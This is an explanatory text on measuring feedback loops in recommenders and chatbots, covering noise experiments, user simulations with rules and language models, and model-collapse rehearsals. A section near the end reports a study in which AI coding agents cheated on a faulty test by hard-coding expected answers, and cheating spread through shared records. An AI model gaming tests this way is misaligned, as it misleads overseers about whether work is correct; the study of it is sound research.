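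Four videos are far too few, because the videos differ for many other reasons. Wager and colleagues show that the standard error of the estimate is roughly s/(v√n), where s and v are the standard deviations of the next predictions and the noise, and n is the number of videos. Here s is about 3 minutes and v is 1 minute, so the standard error with four videos is 1.5, three times the estimate. With 10,000 videos it falls to 0.03. The service could disturb its viewers less by using noise of a tenth of a minute, but it would then need a million videos for the same precision. It can reduce this number by first subtracting from each next prediction the part it could have expected from the video's current prediction.

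A standard error of 0.03 is more than small enough to detect a loop. But when the loop is strong, even an error this small leaves the resting value very uncertain, as in the earlier examples.

Real feedback may also be stronger at some levels than at others, or jump at a threshold above which the system promotes an item. Wager and colleagues extend the method to such cases by measuring the effect of noise around each level and joining the results into a curve. They tested this on about 100,000 logged data points from a model in use at a search engine. They added artificial feedback according to half a dozen rules, and the method recovered the feedback's approximate shape. The trial supports the statistical method, though they had specified where it should look for a jump. Because the feedback was simulated, the trial doesn't show how much feedback the search engine had.

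The method works only on a model that is already in use. A developer can measure the current model's loop strength before releasing a successor, but has to assume that people will respond similarly to the successor. Small random changes won't trigger every kind of response. A publisher can't adapt to a ranking bonus given to random posts, and users who would stop trusting a model after a large change may not notice a slight one. Some systems can't use random changes at all. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulations keep lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

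A chatbot developer could try something similar by making the current model slightly warmer for a randomly chosen group of users and slightly cooler for the rest, then comparing what the two groups write and how they rate the replies over the following weeks. This would measure how people respond to warmth, but not what happens when the developer trains on the ratings, because both groups' ratings go into a single new model that everyone then receives.

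## Simulating users with hand-written rules

Replay leaves out people's reactions to the new model. In an agent-based simulation, developers model these reactions with hand-written rules for how people behave. Much of this work concerns recommenders, and *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists several simulators that researchers have tested and used, including RecSim NG, RecLab and Siren.

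### Building a simulation

Suppose a video service offers equal numbers of documentaries and comedies, and its developer wants to know how a new recommender would affect someone who mildly prefers documentaries.

The developer first creates a population of simulated users and gives each one preferences. For example, one user might give each documentary a weight of 0.6 and each comedy a weight of 0.4. A full simulation would have hundreds or thousands of users with different weights, which the developer would invent or estimate from records.

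Next, the simulated user needs a rule for choosing videos. This one picks each video with probability proportional to its weight, so if half the list is documentaries, they make up 60% of what the user watches. Other simulated users pick at random or always take the top recommendation.

A drift rule sets how watching changes a user's preferences. Many simulations don't have one, so preferences stay fixed. Here, the weight for documentaries moves a tenth of the way towards the share of documentaries in what the user just watched.

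The system then produces a list, the user chooses from it, and the developer retrains the system on the choices. In this example, retraining gives the next list the same proportions as the user's latest viewing. If 60% of the user's choices in the first round are documentaries, the second list contains 60% documentaries, and the user picks them (0.6 × 0.6)/(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69% of the time.

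Real simulations draw each choice at random, so developers repeat the run many times and average the results. They also simulate the same users without the recommender, which here means always showing equal numbers of both. The table gives the expected share of documentaries in the user's viewing.

| Round | No recommender | Recommender, fixed tastes | Recommender, drifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
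| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

Most of the increase comes from the data loop, since it happens even if the user's tastes never change. Drift matters more once the recommender is gone. If the service switched it off after round 5, the user with fixed tastes would go back to watching 60% documentaries, while the user whose tastes drift would watch 68%. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) presents this kind of comparison as a main advantage of simulation, because simulated runs can differ in one chosen respect, while real services differ in many at once.

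### One recommender, two conclusions

As described earlier, automated accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations were led to extreme videos, but browsing records suggested that real viewers mostly were not. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which both findings could be true.

The simulation has 600 users, ordered from left to right by their politics, and 600 items: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user has a fixed utility for every topic, which is how much they value its items. The more extreme a topic is, the fewer users it appeals to.

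The recommender uses collaborative filtering. It finds the ten users whose histories are most like the current user's and scores each item by how many of them consumed it, giving more weight to the most similar users. It then offers 20 items that are new to the user.

Every user first makes about 60 choices, with probabilities proportional to utility, to fill the recommender's records. The researchers then pick a user at random, replace that user's history with a single item, and let the user start again from there. They do this with two choice rules.

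When users chose at random from the 20 items, far-left and far-right items became more common in their recommendations wherever the users started. When they started on the far right, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose by preference, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have without the recommender. The researchers made that comparison by calculating what each user would choose from the whole catalogue.

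A recommender can show a user more of a topic and still reduce how much of it the user consumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives each far-right item a utility of 4, each right-wing item 2, each centre item 1 and everything else 0, and picks items with probability proportional to utility. Choosing from the whole catalogue, this user would pick far-right items 300/(300 + 250 + 200) = 40% of the time. The recommender's list is 15% far-right, 45% right and 40% centre, so far-right items are more common there than in the catalogue, where they make up 12.5%. But the user picks them from the list only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 32% of the time, because the list replaces left-wing items, which the user would have ignored, with items the user might pick instead of far-right ones. A user who picked at random would choose far-right items 12.5% of the time from the catalogue and 15% from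 the list, so the recommender would increase that user's far-right consumption.

The recommender is the same, so the opposite conclusions come from the users' rule. They also come partly from how the effect was measured. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured a change over time for the random users, but for the others they measured the difference from having no recommender.

They compare their model to an "existence proof" and test only one set of parameters. The result depends on how few people like a topic, not on the topic's politics, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. Because users' tastes are fixed in the model, it can't show whether recommendations make anyone's views more extreme, which was the original fear.

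### Individual and collective diversity

Another common question is whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom consumed one new item per round. The simulation gave more weight to items near the top of the list, with the second getting 57% of the weight of the first and the tenth 16%. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one that ranked items by each user's true tastes. They found that retraining on users' choices made their behaviour more alike without giving them items they valued more.

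Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, tried to replicate this and found that the conclusion depended on one line among hundreds in their code. That line set which pairs of users were compared to measure similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the algorithm currently rated as most similar, and by this measure all the recommenders made people more alike than the ideal one did. Winecoff and colleagues had at first paired users by their true tastes, and by that measure two of the recommenders made people less alike than the ideal one did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so a developer should choose one before seeing the results.

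Individual diversity and collective diversity can also change in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each buy one product ten times, and no two buy the same product. If they all switch to buying the same five bestsellers twice each, every person's purchases become more varied, but the group now buys five products instead of ten.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated shoppers using the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. The shoppers followed the recommender with a set probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose by their own rule. The researchers retrained the recommender every month for two simulated years. Moving from no adoption to full adoption spread each person's purchases more evenly, lowering a standard measure of inequality by 11% to 35% depending on the recommender. For most recommenders,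 it also concentrated total sales on fewer products. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer found the same two effects, which supports their direction but not their simulated sizes.

A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), tracked a similar simulation month by month and added data on music listening. Individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from recommendations is illusory. That seems too strong, because diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options are the items they have consumed most often, which could narrow their choices without any recommender. In the music data, where the difference was clearest, people who followed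 recommendations still ended up listening to more varied music than those who didn't.

### Rules that build in drift

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, mostly Facebook researchers, assumed that recommendations strengthen existing tastes. In their model, a person who leans towards a video is slightly more likely to like it than the recommender predicts, and a person who leans against it is slightly less likely. The gap is largest for moderate leanings. At one plausible setting (a sensitivity of 0.1), someone with a predicted 62% chance of liking a video has a real chance of 66%, while at a predicted 95% the gap almost disappears. When the recommender learns from the response and raises its prediction, the person's real chance rises above the new prediction too.

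Kalimeris and colleagues proved that under this rule the recommender's estimate of a person's tastes gets stronger in every round. The only exception is a person with no preferences at all, and even a slight preference moves them away from that state. The proof doesn't show how fast the estimate grows, and growth may become negligible once opinions are firm. The direction of the feedback also depends closely on the assumed rule. A rule under which people get bored with repetition could produce dampening feedback instead.

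In a large experiment on a real video recommender, showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. This is evidence that a platform can apply the remedy without losing engagement, but it doesn't establish that real users' tastes drift as they do in the model.

*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer set how often simulated users ignore the recommendations, how far they trust the ranking over their own tastes, and how often they choose at random. The experiment used 2,000 invented users and treated half of the items as harmful. Some users consumed mostly harmful items, some mostly neutral ones, and some a mixture. When 90% of users had mixed histories, the recommender drew users at both extremes towards the other kind of content. When each group was a third of the population, there was almost no such effect. Collaborative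 filtering can recommend items from one extreme to users at the other because mixed users' histories overlap with both.

The strong result therefore requires both an unusual population and compliant users, who ignored the list at most 10% of the time in these tests. Their tastes were fixed, so the "drift" was a change in what they consumed. Coppolillo and colleagues didn't retrain the recommender during the simulation, although it received each user's updated history.

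### Choosing between choice rules

Because so much depends on the choice rule, developers need a way to tell which one is realistic. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 rules against the film ratings of 2,461 real people. They set up the simulation with ratings from 2008, simulated the next two years in 30-day steps, and compared the simulated choices with the films people actually rated highly. They measured the share of steps in which at least one film matched and how closely the mix of genres matched, where 1 is identical. The table shows results for four of the rules with one of the five recommenders. The number of picks for the first and last rules follows from their formulas.

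| Choice rule | Films picked per step | Steps with a matching film | Genre match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the top of the list, few picks | About 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.870 |
| Takes the top two | 2 | 2.5% | 0.852 |
| Takes two at random | 2 | 2.7% | 0.850 |
| Favours the top of the list, many picks | About 3.4 | 3.4% | 0.842 |

The rule of taking the top two films and the rule of picking two at random fit the records almost equally well, although they describe very different people. Opposite rules also score best on the two measures, which may have more to do with the number of picks than with realism. A user who picks few films keeps a profile close to the original, which helps the genre match, while one who picks many has more chances of matching a film. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects both measures.

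No single rule suited everyone. With this recommender, the rule that most often gave the best genre match did so for only 25.8% of users. Giving each user their own best rule slightly improved the average genre match with most of the other recommenders, in one case from 0.873 to 0.878. The researchers chose and tested those rules on the same two years of data, so even this gain may not carry over to new data. The real users were also not choosing from the simulated lists, so even a perfect rule would not have reproduced their viewing.

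### Running many possible futures

If a developer can't find the right settings, they can test many and see which ones matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for fairness between groups. The developer lists the design choices, such as the rule for approving loans, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. For every combination, the tool simulates random futures until it can estimate the average increase in unfairness to within about 5%. It then fits a regression, a formula that estimates how much each setting contributes to the differences between combinations.

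In a lending example with 768 combinations, the bank's lending rule accounted for 77% of the variation. A rule that maximized the bank's profit led to less long-term inequality in approvals than one designed to give both groups equal opportunity, possibly because people's credit scores fall when they can't repay a loan. An earlier mathematical analysis reached a similar conclusion, but it used the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

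Running the tool on 33 combinations that together included every pair of settings gave a similar ranking to running it on all of them, and took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

In a policing example, the most important setting was the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hot spots. It accounted for 69% of the variation, against 5% for the share discovered inside them. Such rankings depend on the ranges the developer enters. Here, the first share ranged from 20% to 50% and the second from 80% to 100%. If both had the same effect per percentage point, the first would account for about twice as much variation because its range is wider. The actual ratio is about 14, so the ranges alone probably don't explain the ranking. A police department could use this result to decide what to measure before it buys a program that predicts hot spots.

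The regression can rank only the settings someone included. It also can't show that a whole rule is wrong, such as a lending simulation's rule that rejected applicants never stop applying.

### When a simulation supports a forecast

Winecoff and colleagues contrast two well-known models. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and adjusted its pumps until the water flow matched measurements from the real bay. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do serious ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's simulation of neighbourhoods has almost no realistic detail. It shows that a preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregation, but it doesn't predict what will happen in any particular city.

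Most of the simulations described here are closer to Schelling's, as is the Oakland policing simulation. They show that an effect is possible under stated rules. This can be enough to refute a claim that the effect can't happen, or to persuade a developer to look for it in a trial. But these simulations can't establish how likely the effect is or reliably estimate its size.

To support a forecast, the developer first has to fit the rules to past data, for example by adjusting the rate of drift until the simulation reproduces old viewing records. Even a good fit is not enough, because different rules can produce the same history. In the documentary example, fixed and drifting tastes lead to 77.1% and 77.8% after three rounds, which are too close to tell apart in a noisy log. The two sets of results differ more when the recommender is switched off, so records from a period without it would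 be more informative than a longer log of ordinary use.

A harder test is to predict the effects of a past release using rules fitted only to data from before it. The developer simulates the release and compares the result with what users did. The simulation should do better than a simple guess, such as no change, on several releases, since one success could be luck. She and colleagues know of no data for checking their simulations this way, and they note that deploying every combination on real people would be ethically questionable. A company with years of past releases is better placed to run this test.

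The developer should then vary the uncertain settings and replace the choice and drift rules with others that fit past data about equally well. If the direction of the effect stays the same, the developer can rely on that direction even if the size remains uncertain. If the direction reverses, as in the model by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the developer needs to find out how people really choose before using the simulation to decide on a release.

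*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*

A more basic objection, raised in a 2022 paper, is that a good simulator requires an understanding of users as complex as the recommender. A developer who had that understanding might not need the simulation. The objection is weaker for long-run effects, because a developer can know how people respond in one round without being able to work out by hand what will happen over fifty.

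A simulation can't reveal a feedback loop that nobody wrote into it. None of the recommender models above includes publishers who change what they make in response to the ranking, so none could have predicted the angrier posts that publishers described after Facebook's 2018 change. Hand-written rules are also better for simulating choices from a list than conversations, because a rule can pick one of 20 videos but can't write a plausible reply to a chatbot. A chatbot developer using this method can therefore simulate only summary numbers, such as the share of flattering answers and how often users approve of them.

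## Simulating users with language models

Each message a user sends a chatbot depends on the answer before it. A language model can write such messages, so developers often prompt one to play the user and let it talk to the system they are testing.

### How a model plays a user

To simulate a user, the developer gives a language model a persona, a goal and the conversation so far, and asks for the user's next message. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from Nubank, a Brazilian bank. The prompt tells the model to write informal Portuguese in short messages with occasional typos. A card supplies the customer's name, city, problem and tone. The model ends the conversation when the bot has solved the problem or transferred the customer to a human.

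Developers can also extract goals from recorded conversations, which keeps the mix of requests realistic. Another option is to train a model to play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that swapped the roles in 384,000 human conversations so that the model learned to write the user's side.

Within one conversation, the prompt of the model simulating the user contains everything written so far. To simulate a person who returns next week, the developer has to save a summary of the first conversation and add it to the next prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so the first conversation can affect the simulated user's behavior in the second only through this summary.

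### Screening customer-service agents at Nubank

Nubank uses simulated customers to choose which versions of its card-support agent to try on real customers. The agent looks up deliveries and orders replacement cards through software tools. In the simulation, a language model generates fictional tool results and keeps them consistent within each conversation, so no real card is ordered.

Alcobaça and colleagues tested the method on four versions of the agent that Nubank had already released. They compared 1,000 real conversations per version with 250 simulated ones, using five automated checks, one of which was whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. The table shows the average failure rate.

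| Version | With real customers | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, but the correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence because it is based on only four data points. The simulation also got the sizes of the differences wrong. Between versions 1 and 4, the failure rate fell by 11 percentage points with real customers but by only 3 in simulation. Between versions 2 and 4, it fell by 14 points with real customers and by 25 in simulation.

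The bank then screened 29 configurations of a newer agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It found failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software to read tool calls. A promising replacement model also failed an information-retrieval check in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use, so the team improved the prompt before trying the new model on customers. In the live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

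This shows that screening can find a good candidate, but not how many good ones it rejects, because Alcobaça and colleagues report live results only for candidates that passed. They also point out that the simulation doesn't test the bank's underlying systems, including delays, side effects and records that persist after a conversation. The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Each conversation was separate, so the simulation could not show whether customers would use the agent differently after a bad experience.

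### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in more detail in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 airline and retail tasks from a standard benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to a customer-service agent. They first had 451 people play the customers, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and the same agent.

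The User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four measure behaviour: communication style, how users share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these four combines several measurements, which compare the value for people with the value for the simulator using the formula 200 × the smaller value/(the sum of both values). For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite phrase, against 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 200 × 15.3/64.3 ≈ 48.

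The fifth score compares users' ratings of the agent after a conversation. The sixth compares how often the agent succeeds with people and with simulated users on tasks of similar difficulty. The table shows the scores for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. The human column comes from comparing separate groups of people with one another.

| Part of the index | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
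| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Simulated customers usually gave complete information early and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. In one task, the agent confused the customer's booking with another. A person just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized and suggested something else the agent could do. Simulated customers made the agent's job easier, and the agent succeeded on up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people.

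GPT-5.1 also overrated the agent when it rated the same conversations as the people who had taken part in them. Its scores were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for task completion.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

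The human standard has its own weakness because the participants were acting out assigned problems. A customer with a real cancelled flight might be less patient. The index compares averages, so a simulator could complain as often as people do but at the wrong moments.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real chatbot users in coding and writing conversations. They had a model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with zero meaning identical distributions. For coding, two sets of real conversations differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The gaps were larger for writing.

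On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely imitated users' terse, commanding style and added thanks and friendliness that real users seldom expressed. Many of the simulators also resembled one another, so a developer who gets the same forecast from several of them may be seeing the same error each time.

### How kindness distorts an approval loop

If a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, the user loop depends on how much more often people approve of flattering replies than candid ones. Suppose real users approve of 60% of flattering replies and 40% of candid ones, a gap of 20 points. Simulated users who are too lenient with all replies might also approve of half the replies that real users reject, which would raise the approval rates to 80% and 70% and shrink the gap to 10 points.

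If the loop strength is proportional to this gap and is really 0.8, general kindness would lead the developer to estimate it at 0.4. In the earlier example, where flattery first rose by 4 percentage points, the developer would forecast a total rise of 6.7 points instead of 20.

Simulated users can exaggerate the feedback loop if they are more generous than real users only toward flattery. Some real people find compliments irritating. If simulated users enjoyed all of them, they might approve of 80% of flattering replies and still only 40% of candid ones, which would make the loop look twice as strong as it is.

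A developer needs to know how a simulated user's reaction changes when the chatbot's behaviour changes. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using recorded conversations in which a chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a user's claim. Huang compared the real user's next message with the one a simulator wrote at the same point, and counted how often real and simulated users disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on the original claim.

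| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

The Claude figures come from a smaller sample, in which the difference for real people was 11.8 points. Most of the simulators pushed back more than people did, so simulated users aren't always too agreeable. But the difference column matters more here, because a developer who used Luna would conclude that a chatbot gains nothing by agreeing with people, and one who used Opus might overestimate the gain.

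Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another model judged to be wrong, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one case, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken. Because Luna objects to a chatbot endorsing users' mistakes far more often than people do, a developer relying on it would underestimate the feedback loop.

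This result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the chatbot had misunderstood the request. If all such messages count, Luna's difference is about the same as real users'. Huang had a language model examine 40 of them, and it judged about half to be disguised insistence. Counting only those would leave a smaller shortfall. Showing Luna examples of real replies didn't help. Huang also cites experiments by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, so not all simulations fail this way.

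Simulated users may also stay when real ones would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers never walked away and were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A simulation with such users can't reveal a sampling loop, in which dissatisfied people disappear from the data.

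Even a randomized comparison of two chatbots can mislead if the language model simulates different kinds of users for each. For example, when a developer compares a warm chatbot with a cool one, the warm chatbot's tone may lead the model to simulate a lonelier person. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports shifts of this kind and recommends treating such experiments as observational by default. Specifying the relevant traits in the persona reduces the problem. The developer can also check an outcome that the chatbot can't affect, such as the user's age, since a difference between the groups would show that the model is simulating different kinds of people in each.

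### Whether simulated users change over weeks

The fidelity tests above cover single replies or conversations, but a user loop may take months, during which people come to trust a chatbot, rely on it or adopt its opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how opinions are adopted and proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population settles on a false belief.

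Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 people. In every round, everyone receives noisy evidence about some fact. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's answer a weight of λ₂. People count their own views twice because they treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence when it already includes those views. Each pass from people to the chatbot and back multiplies the confidence that comes from this double counting by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1, but the group becomes certain of something false if it is greater than 1.

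With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But this assumes that the chatbot's confidence grows with every person who talks to it. If it averaged their views instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-nano. Each started with a written opinion taken from an online debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their own. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended up close together near one end of the scale.

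The instructions produced much of this result. They specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and the simulation supplied no new outside evidence. The model may also tend to converge when it repeatedly summarizes and rewrites text. A developer who copies the design should add a run in which the authority ignores the group, to see how much convergence remains without the feedback loop.

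Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real use by analysing a year of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations described earlier. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially those about morality, politics and religion. On these topics, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

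Updating a model also changes how it behaves, so people might ask for different things even if the new version had learned nothing from users. The site's users may also have changed, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% individually. All six measures again suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred.

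*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) measures how much real users change. It followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex, and their share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users, so the lock-in analysis and simulators fitted to WildChat may not represent ordinary users.

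A simulation of long-term use should therefore include people joining and leaving, and most simulated users should keep their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson measured things like topics and message length, so their finding of stable habits doesn't rule out changes in belief or emotional reliance. To test a simulator directly, a developer could give it real users' first month of conversations, simulate the next five months, and compare the simulated changes with what those users did.

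### When the users are AI agents

When a system works mainly with other AI agents, a developer can build the test population from the same models that will be deployed, without having to imitate humans. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that used this approach to study how cheating spreads.

The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They were instructed not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, and they could report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

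One agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input, which creates a data loop without retraining. Testing agents individually would have missed most of it. Rejecting the cheats didn't reliably break the loop. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing them.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. No work was marked as accepted. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Copying was one cause, and seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat.

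The result varied greatly with the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A developer therefore can't assume these rates apply to another system, but can rerun the experiment with its own models and tasks before release.

Using the real models removes the problem of imitation, but the setting can still be unrealistic. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. The models' parameters were also fixed, so the experiments don't show whether accepted cheats would make a successor worse if they entered its training data.

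## Rehearsing future rounds of training

Trial retraining changes the model under test, which the language-model simulations above kept fixed. The developer trains a model, generates outputs with it, mixes them into the next training set, trains a successor on that set, and repeats. After each round, the developer tests the successor on original data to measure how far it has drifted.

The result depends heavily on how the developer sets up the rehearsal: what share of each training set comes from the model, whether new output replaces old data or is added to it, whether anyone filters that output, and how many rounds to run. In 2024, two teams published work on "model collapse", the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. Their conclusions seemed to conflict, mainly because one team replaced old data and the other kept it.

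### A shrinking bell curve

In the simplest case, the model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Suppose a developer fits a curve to the heights of 100 people, draws 100 new values from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on.

A sample's values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so their spread around that average is slightly smaller than the true spread. With n samples, the expected variance of the new curve is 1 − 1/n times that of the old one. When n is 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a million samples per round, the same loss takes about a million rounds.

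Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variances offset many with small ones. After 100 rounds with 100 samples each, the median run has about 36% of its original variance. A company gets only one run, so the median is a better guide than the average.

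Keeping the old data limits the loss of variance. In round t, the newest batch is 1/t of the total, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nt²). With n = 100, the first three losses are 1%, 0.25% and 0.11%, and all later losses together matter little. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved that the expected variance approaches sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, or 98.4% when n = 100.

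The developer could also discard old data but add some new measurements of real people in every round. The table compares these options without the n − 1 correction.

| Training data in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values from the latest curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 from the latest curve, 1 real | 68% | 66% |
| 90 from the latest curve, 10 real | 95% | 95% |
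| All earlier data and 100 values from the latest curve | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Even one real measurement per round prevents complete collapse. Like residents' reports in the policing example, it doesn't depend on what the model produced before.

### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several rounds. In one example, the ninth-round model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

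Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing earlier training data with keeping it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, and each round produced as many new stories as the original set contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose from round to round. When the researchers kept everything, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on replacement sets enlarged to the same size as the accumulated data still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set was not the only reason that keeping the data helped.

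They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the total error is the first round's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 1.65.

The sampling settings a developer uses in a rehearsal also affect the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. A rehearsal at a low temperature could therefore overestimate the decline in quality if real users get more varied text.

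Keeping all the data is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain when new ones appear, but it makes each training run larger than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all data stay in a pool and each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The error was higher than when training on all the data but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also fine-tuned three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, for ten rounds. All three deteriorated when new data replaced old data, and none did when data accumulated.

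### What later work settled

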